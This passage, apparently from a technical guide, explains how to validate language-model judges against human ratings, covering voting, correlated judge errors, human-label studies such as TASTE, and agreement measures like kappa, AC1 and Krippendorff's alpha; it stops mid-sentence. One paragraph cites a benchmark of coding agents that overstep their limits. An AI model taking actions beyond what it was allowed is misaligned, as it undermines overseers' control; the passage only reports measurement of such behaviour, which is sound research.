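Dev and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a pilot, with three graders per task. They calculate that the essay sample could reliably detect only differences of about 3.5 points or more, and the difference they found was smaller. The result doesn't show that the model can replace experts, whose grades were the standard for both. An organisation that now pays untrained people to apply a rubric has good reason to try a model, but it still needs some expert grades to check the model against.

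### Examples, shuffling and longer reasoning

A judge model may apply a criterion better after seeing a few example works with their correct verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on a dataset of 1,240 chemistry answers with 27 yes/no criteria. Without examples, Gemini 3 Flash matched the graders' verdict in 78.0% of 819 test cases. Five examples per criterion, balanced between "met" and "not met", raised this to 80.7%. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but made 32 correct ones wrong. In a separate run, 20 examples gave 80.8% at about twice the cost of using none.

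An earlier and much smaller language model had reached 86.8% accuracy after being fine-tuned on graded answers to the same four questions. Its accuracy fell to 61–69% when its developers trained it on three questions and tested it on the fourth. Fine-tuning therefore suits an exam that asks the same questions every year, but an editor with a new rubric has no graded reports to train on.

If a criterion has several answer options, the system can shuffle them so that a judge model's preference for a position, such as the first, does not always favour the same answer. The toolkit does this by default and assigns points by the option's content, not its position. A system can also let the judge model reason longer before answering, which costs more and takes more time. Rao and Callison-Burch consider the evidence on longer reasoning mixed and leave it as a setting.

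They compared several configurations on 80 of the chatbot conversations. The table shows exact agreement with the reference labels under the default settings (shuffled options and three examples per criterion) and the change in percentage points under other settings.

| Configuration | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without shuffling | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
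| Without examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Three or five votes by the same model | up to +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |
| Without any of the safeguards | −3.1 | −2.7 | −0.2 |

No setting was best for all three models, and the default did worse than simpler versions on Llama. The choice of model mattered far more than the settings. Each configuration ran only once, so differences of a point or two may be chance. A language model wrote both the conversations and their reference labels, so the test shows how sensitive the verdicts are to the settings more than how well they match people's judgments.

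In an earlier run on all 100 conversations, Gemini 3 Flash consistently graded too generously. It rated 61 answers "very satisfied", compared with 19 in the labels, and caught only 2 of the 14 answers that were too long. It also passed 11 of the 28 answers that contained factual errors, while wrongly failing only 2 of the 72 accurate ones. Because most answers were accurate, it scored 87% on that criterion despite missing about two in five of the answers with errors.

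### What a vote can and cannot fix

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same report from one call to the next. The usual remedy is to ask several times and take the majority. If each call is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the majority of three calls is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each call independently gives the right verdict with probability *p*, a majority vote of three calls is right with probability about 0.90 when *p* is 0.8, so voting helps. When *p* is 0.3, that probability is about 0.22, so voting makes the wrong verdict more likely. For example, a model that wrongly gives credit for "available on request" in seven calls out of ten will usually still give it after a vote.

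In RuVerBench, using five votes instead of one raised balanced accuracy by as much as 4.3 points on coding logs and 1.1 on research reports, and further votes added little. But on about a fifth of the coding criteria, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong more often than right, and using five votes instead of one lowered its accuracy on those criteria from 10.5% to 4.4%.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Repeated votes by the small model Qwen3-1.7B had almost perfectly correlated errors, and using five votes instead of one raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. When pairs of models debated their verdicts, accuracy sometimes rose by 30 points. However, the study's software had replaced unreadable replies with a default verdict without logging it, so the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from the debate.

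Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

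9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, because no weighting can recover the right answer from judges that share the same mistake.

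Shared error may be a smaller problem for concrete criteria than for these sentence pairs, many of which people also disagree about. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 on research reports overlapped by only 16% on average, though that is still more than chance. If the figure is the share of two models' combined errors that both made, independent models with similar error rates would overlap by about 4%. Peng and colleagues did not test a mixed panel, so how much it would help is unknown. In Rao and Callison-Burch's chatbot test, a vote among the three models in the table agreed with the labels 57.1% of the time, less often than Gemini alone, because two weaker judges could outvote the strongest.

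A second judge model can still help find doubtful verdicts. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade the three AI research assistants, the two models agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts (kappa 0.53). They disagreed more often on criteria that required critical analysis (27.9%) than on those that required a list (14.8%). They ranked the three assistants in the same order on only 15 of 65 questions, which helps explain why the gap between the top two was significant under one model and not the other.

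Claude cost about 4 cents per verdict and Gemini less than 1 cent. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini gave credit and Claude did not. Gemini may have been too lenient or Claude too strict, and nobody had collected the human verdicts needed to tell which.

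## Collecting human judgments to compare with

To avoid the same gap, the editor also needs people to judge a sample of the reports. Their verdicts will serve as reference labels, so a careless human judgment can make a correct verdict from the judge model look wrong, or hide a real error.

### Designing the human study

The editor first has to choose which reports to include. A random sample of recent submissions represents the usual workload, but it may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If one report in 100 cites an invented source, a random sample of 200 will contain about two. Even ten would be too few, because a judge model that caught eight of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If it caught 32 out of 40, the range would narrow to about 64% to 91%.

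The editor should deliberately include weak, middling and excellent reports, and record how over-represented each kind is. Without that record, nobody can work out how the automated reviewer would do on ordinary submissions. Planting invented sources in sound reports is a quick way to get more faulty ones, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

Several people who know the field, ideally at least three, then judge each report independently, using the same rubric as the judge model. They should not see the model's verdicts, because someone who has just read "met" with a persuasive quotation attached is more likely to answer "met" too. The agreement figure would then partly measure the model's influence on the reviewers.

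People and models also need to be given the same material. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) had graduate students check whether the criticisms in peer reviews were true of the papers, and compared their answers with those of language models. The students could search the web and read the authors' replies to the reviewers, while the models received only the main text and tables. Some disagreements arose because an appendix was missing or the software had garbled the PDF. When Claude Sonnet 4 also received the authors' replies, its kappa with the students rose from 0.378 to 0.416.

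A pilot with about ten reports will show which criteria people interpret differently. The editor can then fix the wording, but should leave the pilot reports out of the later comparison. After the main round, the editor measures human–human agreement from the independent answers, before anybody discusses them. Raw percentage agreement can mislead when nearly every report gets the same verdict, so most studies also report kappa. The editor should keep each person's answers even after combining them into a majority label, because some methods, such as the alternative annotator test, compare the judge model with one person at a time.

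Finally, the editor sets some reports aside as the validation set and uses the others to choose a model, adjust the instructions and find examples. All the verdicts on a report have to stay in the same set. If the judge model's examples include one verdict on the dental report, the other verdicts on that report are no longer a fair test. An editor who tries five versions of the instructions and keeps the one with the best validation score has tuned on the validation set, and needs new reports to get an unbiased score.

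### How much experts disagree

Even a well-run study will probably show more disagreement than the editor expects. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Each committee accepted less than a quarter of the papers, so they could easily agree on many rejections. Two committees that accepted 22.5% of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

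The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23%, and the organisers estimated that a second round of reviewing would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, reanalyzed its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. The scores did not correlate with later citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the editor should probably trust human labels that mark a report as failing more than labels that rank it among the best.

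The smaller judgments behind an acceptance decision can also be unreliable. Ryu and colleagues split reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2021 and 2023 into 657 separate points. They called a stated weakness "misinformed" if it was incorrect or relied on an incorrect premise about the paper, and a question misinformed if the paper already answered it. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed. An editor who used published reviews as reference labels would therefore sometimes mark an automated reviewer down for leaving out a false complaint.

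These percentages also come from human judgments. The 15 students worked in groups of three with similar research interests, and spent 244 hours in total. Each student first scored the points alone on a five-point scale. When scores for a point differed by two or more, the students rechecked it without seeing each other's scores, and changed their own only if they found a clear mistake. Even after this recheck, the median Krippendorff's alpha across the groups was 0.489, and the highest was 0.663. The groups then discussed the remaining disagreements. The students had chosen the papers themselves, so the percentages may not hold for the whole conference.

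The disagreement arose partly because a single criticism could combine true and false premises, which people weighed differently. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a language model split each argument into its premises, including unstated ones, and asked about each premise separately. For arguments, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's kappa with the students from 0.124 to 0.402. Narrow questions improve the human study for the same reason they improve the rubric.

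### Discussion and filtering in TASTE

Nobody can look up whether a proposed study will turn out to be worthwhile. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to get reliable labels for this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 generated questions that could have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. They kept 45 questions, and the model wrote three new proposals for each, 135 in all.

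Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (the work of a full-time researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores.

For an independent check, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, because two people who have just talked to each other will naturally agree more. The table shows how often researchers in different pairs agreed about proposals written for the same question. Ties do not count, so chance agreement would be 50%.

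| Confidence of the researcher whose preference is tested | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion by itself did not help. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% only when the team kept just the preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so chance could have shifted it by about 12 points in either direction. Still, when the team averaged the scores two partners had given before talking, agreement with the other pair was only 57%, which suggests that the conversation added something beyond averaging.

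Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. Discussion can resolve most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about how a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently. These disagreements may persist between competent researchers even after long discussion.

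A second filter kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart. Among confident preferences after discussion, this raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but on only 18 comparisons. To get more comparisons, Baig and colleagues also paired proposals written for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew a score for each one from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher. Here the same filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%, on 135 comparisons.

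These filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After a limit of ten appearances per proposal, 92 pairs remained, and the researchers' estimated agreement with the labels was 77%. That estimate depends on several choices:

- Removing the surplus pairs at random instead of by the team's rule gives anything from 70% to 82%.
- On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.
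- Without the four proposals that appear most often, agreement on the remaining 52 pairs is about 70%.

One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures how well a model predicts that person's taste, even though others checked the labels.

### How the models did

Fable 5 was the most accurate of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%, compared with an average of about 52%. A single model guessing on all 92 pairs would score at least ten points above or below 50% only about one time in twenty. But if 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% when it scored one proposal at a time. But these tests used the same 92 pairs, so any luck in the sample would affect them all.

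The headline figures come from models that had the researchers' rubric, which helped some models far more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 40% to 55% with the rubric, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained two points and Kimi K3 gained one. Fable 5 scored 46% without it. Adding examples of the researchers' past judgments raised Kimi K3 to 66% but lowered Claude Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. Models often used the examples to guess which techniques a given researcher liked instead of judging the proposal.

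The wording of the task also mattered. The standard instructions asked the model to predict a particular researcher's preference. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own judgment instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, overtaking Fable 5, which stayed at 60%. That 11-point change is larger than most of the differences between the models, so the benchmark can't support a ranking of them.

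Baig and colleagues found two biases, one of which is sensitivity to the order of the proposals. Swapping the two proposals changed the probability that the worst model gave to a proposal by an average of 25 percentage points. For Fable 5 the average change was about 4 points, the same as when it answered an identical question twice. The reported scores average both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

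The other bias concerns how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, which the rubric told both people and models to ignore. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on fit with the question 42% of the time, compared with 5% for other pairs. With the question visible, 16 of the 19 models scored 36% or lower on these pairs. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on average. The sample is tiny and the models may be making the same mistakes on the same few pairs, but the pattern suggests that they were rewarding fit with the question, which the researchers had agreed not to reward.

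Newer models have not closed the gap. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out the month after Fable 5 and were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance under the standard instructions. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. Progress on other tasks evidently does not automatically carry over to this one. If a model scores below chance by more than luck can explain, it is probably detecting real differences between the proposals but choosing the wrong ones.

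These results still don't establish that models judge proposals worse than a researcher does. The researchers behind the 77% figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague and revised their scores, while the models had no such discussion. The pairs were also chosen because one researcher had a clear preference.

Another objection is that neither side had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals alone and 60 minutes to discuss them, which comes to ten minutes per proposal. The proposals were about 280 words long, so ten minutes is enough to read one carefully, but hardly enough to check whether somebody has already done the proposed work. The models mostly answered within a few thousand tokens and worked from the text they were given.

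The objection is partly right. More time would probably reduce misreadings and gaps in people's knowledge of earlier work, which together caused about a quarter of the disagreements. In a side study with proposals of about 500 words and no discussion, researchers agreed only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers had needed both more time and a discussion. More time would do less to reduce differences in what people value. The evidence for models is mixed, since only Fable 5 improved with longer reasoning in both formats.

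### What filtering costs

Filtering makes the labels more reliable by removing the cases on which people are unsure. After discussion, 285 comparisons between proposals for the same question were not ties. Requiring strong confidence left 58 of them, and requiring the two-point gap left 18, or 6%. The 83% agreement applies only to those 18 comparisons.

If the editor filtered the dental reports in the same way, the validation set would show whether the judge model can tell an excellent report from a poor one. The editor would learn little about how the model judges reports near the acceptance threshold, which is where the editor most needs help. The model could score 95% on the clear cases and do no better than chance on the others, and the validation score would not show this.

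Filtering out hard cases is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a model has any skill, since noisy labels can hide a weak signal. An editor who plans to act on the verdicts should keep the hard cases and report them separately, with the human–human agreement for each group. The TASTE data can be split this way on a small scale. Fable 5 matched the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where most of the researchers from the other discussion pair supported it, and on 56% of the 16 where most opposed it. It is doubtful that matching the label is the right goal on those 16 pairs.

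### When two answers are defensible

Some cases are hard because the rubric permits more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from error because a person who reads the report perfectly could still accept either verdict. Most studies still make people choose one, and the choice then depends on habit.

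Suppose the editor is choosing between two judge models for the criterion "The report states its limits". Of the ten reports available, three clearly state their limits and three clearly do not. The other four contain only one sentence about limits, "results may vary elsewhere", which a strict reader would reject and a generous one would accept. The researchers consider both answers reasonable, but tend to be strict when forced to choose.

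| Reports | Defensible answers | Researchers' forced answer | Judge model A | Judge model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | met | met | 3 met | 3 met |
| 3 | not met | not met | 3 not met | 1 not met, 2 met |
| 4 | met or not met | not met | 4 met | 4 not met |
| **Matches the forced answer** | | | **6 of 10** | **8 of 10** |
| **Gives a defensible answer** | | | **10 of 10** | **8 of 10** |

The usual comparison would favor model B, even though B passed two reports that omit their limitations. Model A's decisions were all defensible. It lost four points only because it interpreted the vague sentence generously, while the researchers interpreted it strictly. Asking more researchers would not help, because they share the habit of interpreting it strictly.

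Guerdan and colleagues propose asking people for every answer they consider reasonable, called a "response set", and comparing the judge model's answers with that set. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The judge models that looked best under forced choices, where only one answer is allowed, performed up to 31% worse than those their method selected.

The 31% loss is the worst case, and it is less certain how often an editor would lose that much. The experiments in an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), used existing datasets in which people had given only one answer. The researchers therefore had to assume how often a person who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, and they repeated the comparison under a range of assumptions. When they assumed that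 people rarely found both answers reasonable, some measures based on forced choices did almost as well as response sets. The losses grew as they assumed that people accepted both answers more often.

Response sets also take more effort to give, but Guerdan and colleagues found that a study does not need them for every work. About 100 works with both a forced answer and a response set were enough to estimate how people convert one into the other. When the remaining forced answers were corrected with that estimate, the judge models selected were almost as good as those chosen with complete information. If only forced answers exist, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the distribution of human answers with the distribution of the model's answers over repeated calls. Two "met" verdicts and one "not met" then count as a split rather than as "met", the majority label.

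Their first recommendation is to remove ambiguity from the task where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it. For the vague sentence about limits, the editor could rule that a limit counts only if it names something specific, such as the single clinic or the short follow-up. That makes the four ambiguous reports clear, and both the researchers and the judge model can apply the rule.

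Such a rule works less well for persuasiveness or originality, where the editor may not want to declare one reading correct. In such cases, TASTE let researchers mark two proposals as roughly equal, and instructed them to do so rather than force a decision when they felt evenly split. The editor can likewise let researchers answer "either", and then count a judge model's verdict as wrong only when they would reject it.

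## Calculating agreement between the reviewer and people

Once people and the judge model have both judged the validation set, the editor can calculate percentage agreement, which is the number of works on which their verdicts match divided by the total number of works. This measure is easy to understand, but it includes matches that would have happened by chance, and on a five-level scale it treats verdicts one level apart the same as verdicts four levels apart. The other common measures fix some of these problems but have their own limitations.

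| Measure | Suits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Verdicts or levels of any kind | Matches due to chance; the size of a disagreement |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered verdicts such as "met" and "not met" | The size of a disagreement |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered levels | Most of the effect of small disagreements, even if they all go the same way |
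| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, missing verdicts, most kinds of scale | Which rater causes the disagreement |
| Correlation | Numerical scores or ranks | Whether one rater scores higher than the other throughout |

### The same agreement, different kappas

Suppose the automated reviewer and a researcher each pass or fail 100 reports, most of which are sound.

| Mostly sound reports | Researcher passes | Researcher fails | Total |
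|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer passes** | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| **Reviewer fails** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 reports, or 85%. But two raters who passed 90% and 85% of reports without reading them would also agree often. Both would pass 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the reports and both would fail 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, so chance agreement is 78%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

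kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.32

Now take 100 reports of which the researcher fails half.

| Mixed reports | Researcher passes | Researcher fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer passes** | 43 | 8 | 51 |
| **Reviewer fails** | 7 | 42 | 49 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Agreement is again 85%, but chance agreement is only 0.51 × 0.50 + 0.49 × 0.50 = 50%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70.

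Part of the difference in kappa is real. The reviewer failed 42 of the 50 reports that the researcher failed in the mixed set, but only 5 of 15 in the mostly sound set, and the percentage agreement doesn't show this. Kappa would still have differed if the reviewer had been equally good at spotting failures in both sets, because it depends on how common each verdict is.

### When one verdict is rare

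Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, separates the two effects by holding the raters' accuracy fixed. Suppose two raters each judge 90% of sound reports and 90% of faulty reports correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of reports regardless of the mix of sound and faulty ones. The table shows the results of Gwet's formulas for three mixes, with AC1, the coefficient Gwet proposes as an alternative to kappa, in the last column.

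| Share of reports that are sound | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.07 | 0.78 |

Gwet considers the fall in kappa a defect because the raters are equally accurate in every row. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters agree on 118 of 125 cases (94.4%), yet a statistic closely related to kappa is slightly below zero.

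AC1 uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance agreement. Gwet assumes that raters guess only when they cannot tell, and that a guess matches the other rater's verdict half the time. A very uneven split of verdicts is then a sign that they guessed little. If *q* is the average of the two raters' pass rates, chance agreement is

2*q*(1 − *q*)

For the mostly sound reports, *q* is 0.875 and chance agreement is 0.22 instead of 0.78. AC1 is therefore (0.85 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.81. For the mixed reports it is 0.70, the same as kappa.

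Several recent studies use AC1 instead of kappa for skewed data. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) does so because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and it also reports two other measures. In one validation set, annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50 cases. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because very few literature search results are relevant.

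AC1 has a serious weakness for checking an automated reviewer, though. A reviewer that passed all 100 of the mostly sound reports without reading them would agree with the researcher on 85% of them and have a kappa of 0. But its AC1 would be 0.83, higher than the 0.81 of the reviewer that found five of the fifteen failures. Gwet's estimate assumes that raters who are not guessing are right, but a judge model can be consistently too lenient.

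The low kappa in the 99% row reflects real disagreement about which reports to fail. Out of 1,000 such reports, each rater would fail 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. That makes 108 failed reports per rater, but only about 18 would be failed by both. The raters are as accurate as before, but an editor who rejected the reports that either rater failed would mostly be rejecting good work.

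The same caution applies to *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on a criterion about reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rare kinds of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity, which is a fair account of the arithmetic. But when violations are so rare, a negative kappa probably also means that the model and the annotators flagged almost none of the same cases. High raw agreement on these two kinds of violation is therefore not evidence that the model can find them.

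Kappa is therefore a poor measure for comparing a judge model's skill on two sets with different shares of faulty reports, but it is a useful warning when the rare verdict is the one that matters. For a criterion such as invented sources, the editor should look at kappa and, above all, at how many invented sources the model found and how many it missed. The study of literature screening similarly includes a separate count of the relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded.

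*Whose Safety?* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side. It omits kappa for one group of papers because the study's labels there were all the same by design, which left kappa undefined. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns, however, that kappa and AC1 are not comparable and that the usual verbal labels for kappa, such as "moderate", do not apply to AC1.

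The simplest safeguard is to publish the counts. *The Kappa Coefficient and the Prevalence of a Diagnosis* (2018) argues that nobody should report kappa alone. For a yes/no criterion, a reader can calculate every measure above from four counts.

### Scores with several levels

On a scale from 1 to 5, scores of 3 and 4 are closer than scores of 1 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa gives partial credit for a near miss:

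credit = 1 − (difference between the scores)² / (largest possible difference)²

With quadratic weights on a five-level scale, two scores that are one level apart get a credit of 0.94, two levels 0.75, three levels 0.44 and four levels 0. *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) shows how to average these credits over the observed pairs of scores and over the pairs expected by chance. The two averages then go into the ordinary kappa formula. Linear weights are stricter and give only 0.75 for a difference of one level.

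Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It compares each score with that rater's own average, so adding a point to all of one rater's scores does not change the correlation. Rank correlation uses only each rater's ranking of the works.

Suppose a researcher puts 25 reports at each of levels 1 to 4, and the automated reviewer scores every report one level higher.

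| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one level | 100% |
| Correlation | 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 |

The reviewer never gives the right score, but its scores correlate perfectly with the researcher's, and its quadratic weighted kappa looks reasonably high. If the editor accepts reports at level 4 or above, they would accept 25 using the researcher's scores and 50 using the reviewer's.

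Comparing the average scores is a simple way to notice the problem. Liu, Brew and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items*, list this among the usual checks on automated scoring, along with quadratic weighted kappa and correlation. They divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation of the scores. Here the result is 0.89, so the shift is nearly as large as the typical spread of the scores, but because it is constant, it is easy to correct once noticed.

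In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) compared correlation with kappa for 54 language models. The models and three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing each with a correct answer. Thirty-six models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Only 27 of these also passed a second test, which compared the kappa between the model and the annotators to the kappas among the annotators.

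Two models can have the same correlation but different kappas. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-Mini-4B both had a correlation of 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62. To explain how a gap between correlation and kappa can arise, Han and colleagues invent a model that scores 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, and give it a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

None of the 54 real models shows anything so extreme, and the same five models lead both rankings, so correlation was a reasonable way to shortlist models for this task. An editor still can't tell from it whether the model's "partly right" means the same as a person's. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because the correlation compares the model with the annotators' average, while the kappa is an average of comparisons with each annotator.

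### Several people and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who have judged the same works. The editor has three researchers, and one of them may have skipped some reports. Krippendorff's alpha can handle both complications:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average squared difference between verdicts on the same work. Expected disagreement is the same average for verdicts drawn at random from everybody's verdicts on all the works. For yes/no verdicts the difference is either 0 or 1. The mostly sound reports received 200 verdicts, 175 passes and 25 fails, with 15 disagreements, so

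alpha = 1 − (199 × 15) / (175 × 25) = 0.32

This is almost the same as kappa, and alpha also falls when one verdict is rare. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, interprets an alpha of zero as raters being unable to distinguish among the works. On this view, a low alpha is appropriate when the works in a sample are nearly all alike, because raters then have little opportunity to show that they can tell them apart.

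The result also depends on the type of scale. Krippendorff gives an example with four raters, twelve works and 7 of the 48 scores missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the scores are treated as category names, 0.815 as ranks, and 0.849 as numbers with equal steps between them. Most of the disagreements were small, so alpha rises when small differences count for less. Anyone who reports alpha for a five-level rubric should say which version they used.

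Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, calculated alpha separately for each of 103 criteria, using 631 German students' answers in economics and medicine, each with two to five human raters. The editor should do the same, because a single figure for the whole rubric could combine near-perfect agreement on whether the report states its limits with almost none on whether the evidence is convincing.

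Adding the judge model to the group and calculating one alpha can hide the model's poor agreement with people. Three people and a model make six pairs, and half contain only people. If the people agree with one another 90% of the time and the model agrees with each of them 60% of the time, average agreement is still 75%. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* by replacing one person at a time with the model and comparing each new alpha with the original group's.

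### Ranking systems and judging single works

Suppose a developer uses a judge model to compare three AI systems, each of which writes 1,000 reports. The judge passes 70% of the reports that people pass and 40% of those that people fail.

| System | People's pass rate | Judge model's pass rate | Agreement on single reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 64% | 68% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| C | 40% | 52% | 64% |

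The judge model ranks the systems in the same order as people do, and the correlation between the two columns of pass rates is exactly 1. But the model gives the wrong verdict on about a third of the reports, and kappa over all 3,000 is only 0.30. Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in each system's pass rate. The remaining error shrinks the gap between A and C from 40 points to 12 but preserves the order.

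Ranking systems correctly depends on the number of reports as well as the judge model's skill. If the judge model passes each report with the probability given above and its errors are independent, it would rank all three systems correctly more than 99% of the time with 1,000 reports per system, but only about a third of the time with 20.

Scoring more reports does not remove a judge model's bias towards one system. Suppose system C writes so fluently that the judge model passes 55% of C's faulty reports instead of 40%. C's pass rate rises to 61%, above B's 58%, while overall agreement on single reports falls only from 66% to 63%. With more reports, the judge model would then be more certain to rank C above B, which is the wrong order.

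He et al. consider rank correlation suitable for checking whether a model ranks systems as people do, but not for showing how closely its judgments match those of individual annotators. Baumartz et al. similarly cite earlier work that found language models could not replace people but could produce similar relative rankings. With only three systems, however, a random order has a one in six chance of matching the human order.

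Agreement on an overall result can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Liu, Brew and colleagues cite a 1996 program that marked algebra answers. It agreed with people on 91% of answers when judging whether the answer was correct, and on 71% when identifying individual errors. The overall result may be enough to rank systems, but the dental report's author needs each verdict to be right.

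### How certain the figure is

A different sample of reports would give a different agreement figure. For *n* independent works with observed agreement *p*, an approximate 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 85% agreement on 100 works, the interval is about 78% to 92%. Kappa can be much less certain. A similar approximation gives an interval of about 0.06 to 0.58 for the mostly sound reports, where kappa was 0.32, and about 0.56 to 0.84 for the mixed ones. With so few failures, moving two or three reports from one cell of the table to another changes kappa considerably.

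The formula for *p* no longer works if the editor counts every verdict as a separate observation. Four criteria on 100 reports make 400 verdicts, and putting 400 into the formula narrows the interval to 82–88%. But verdicts on the same report are not independent. If the software has garbled a table, the judge model may get both the evidence and the method wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same report, the 400 verdicts contain about as much information as

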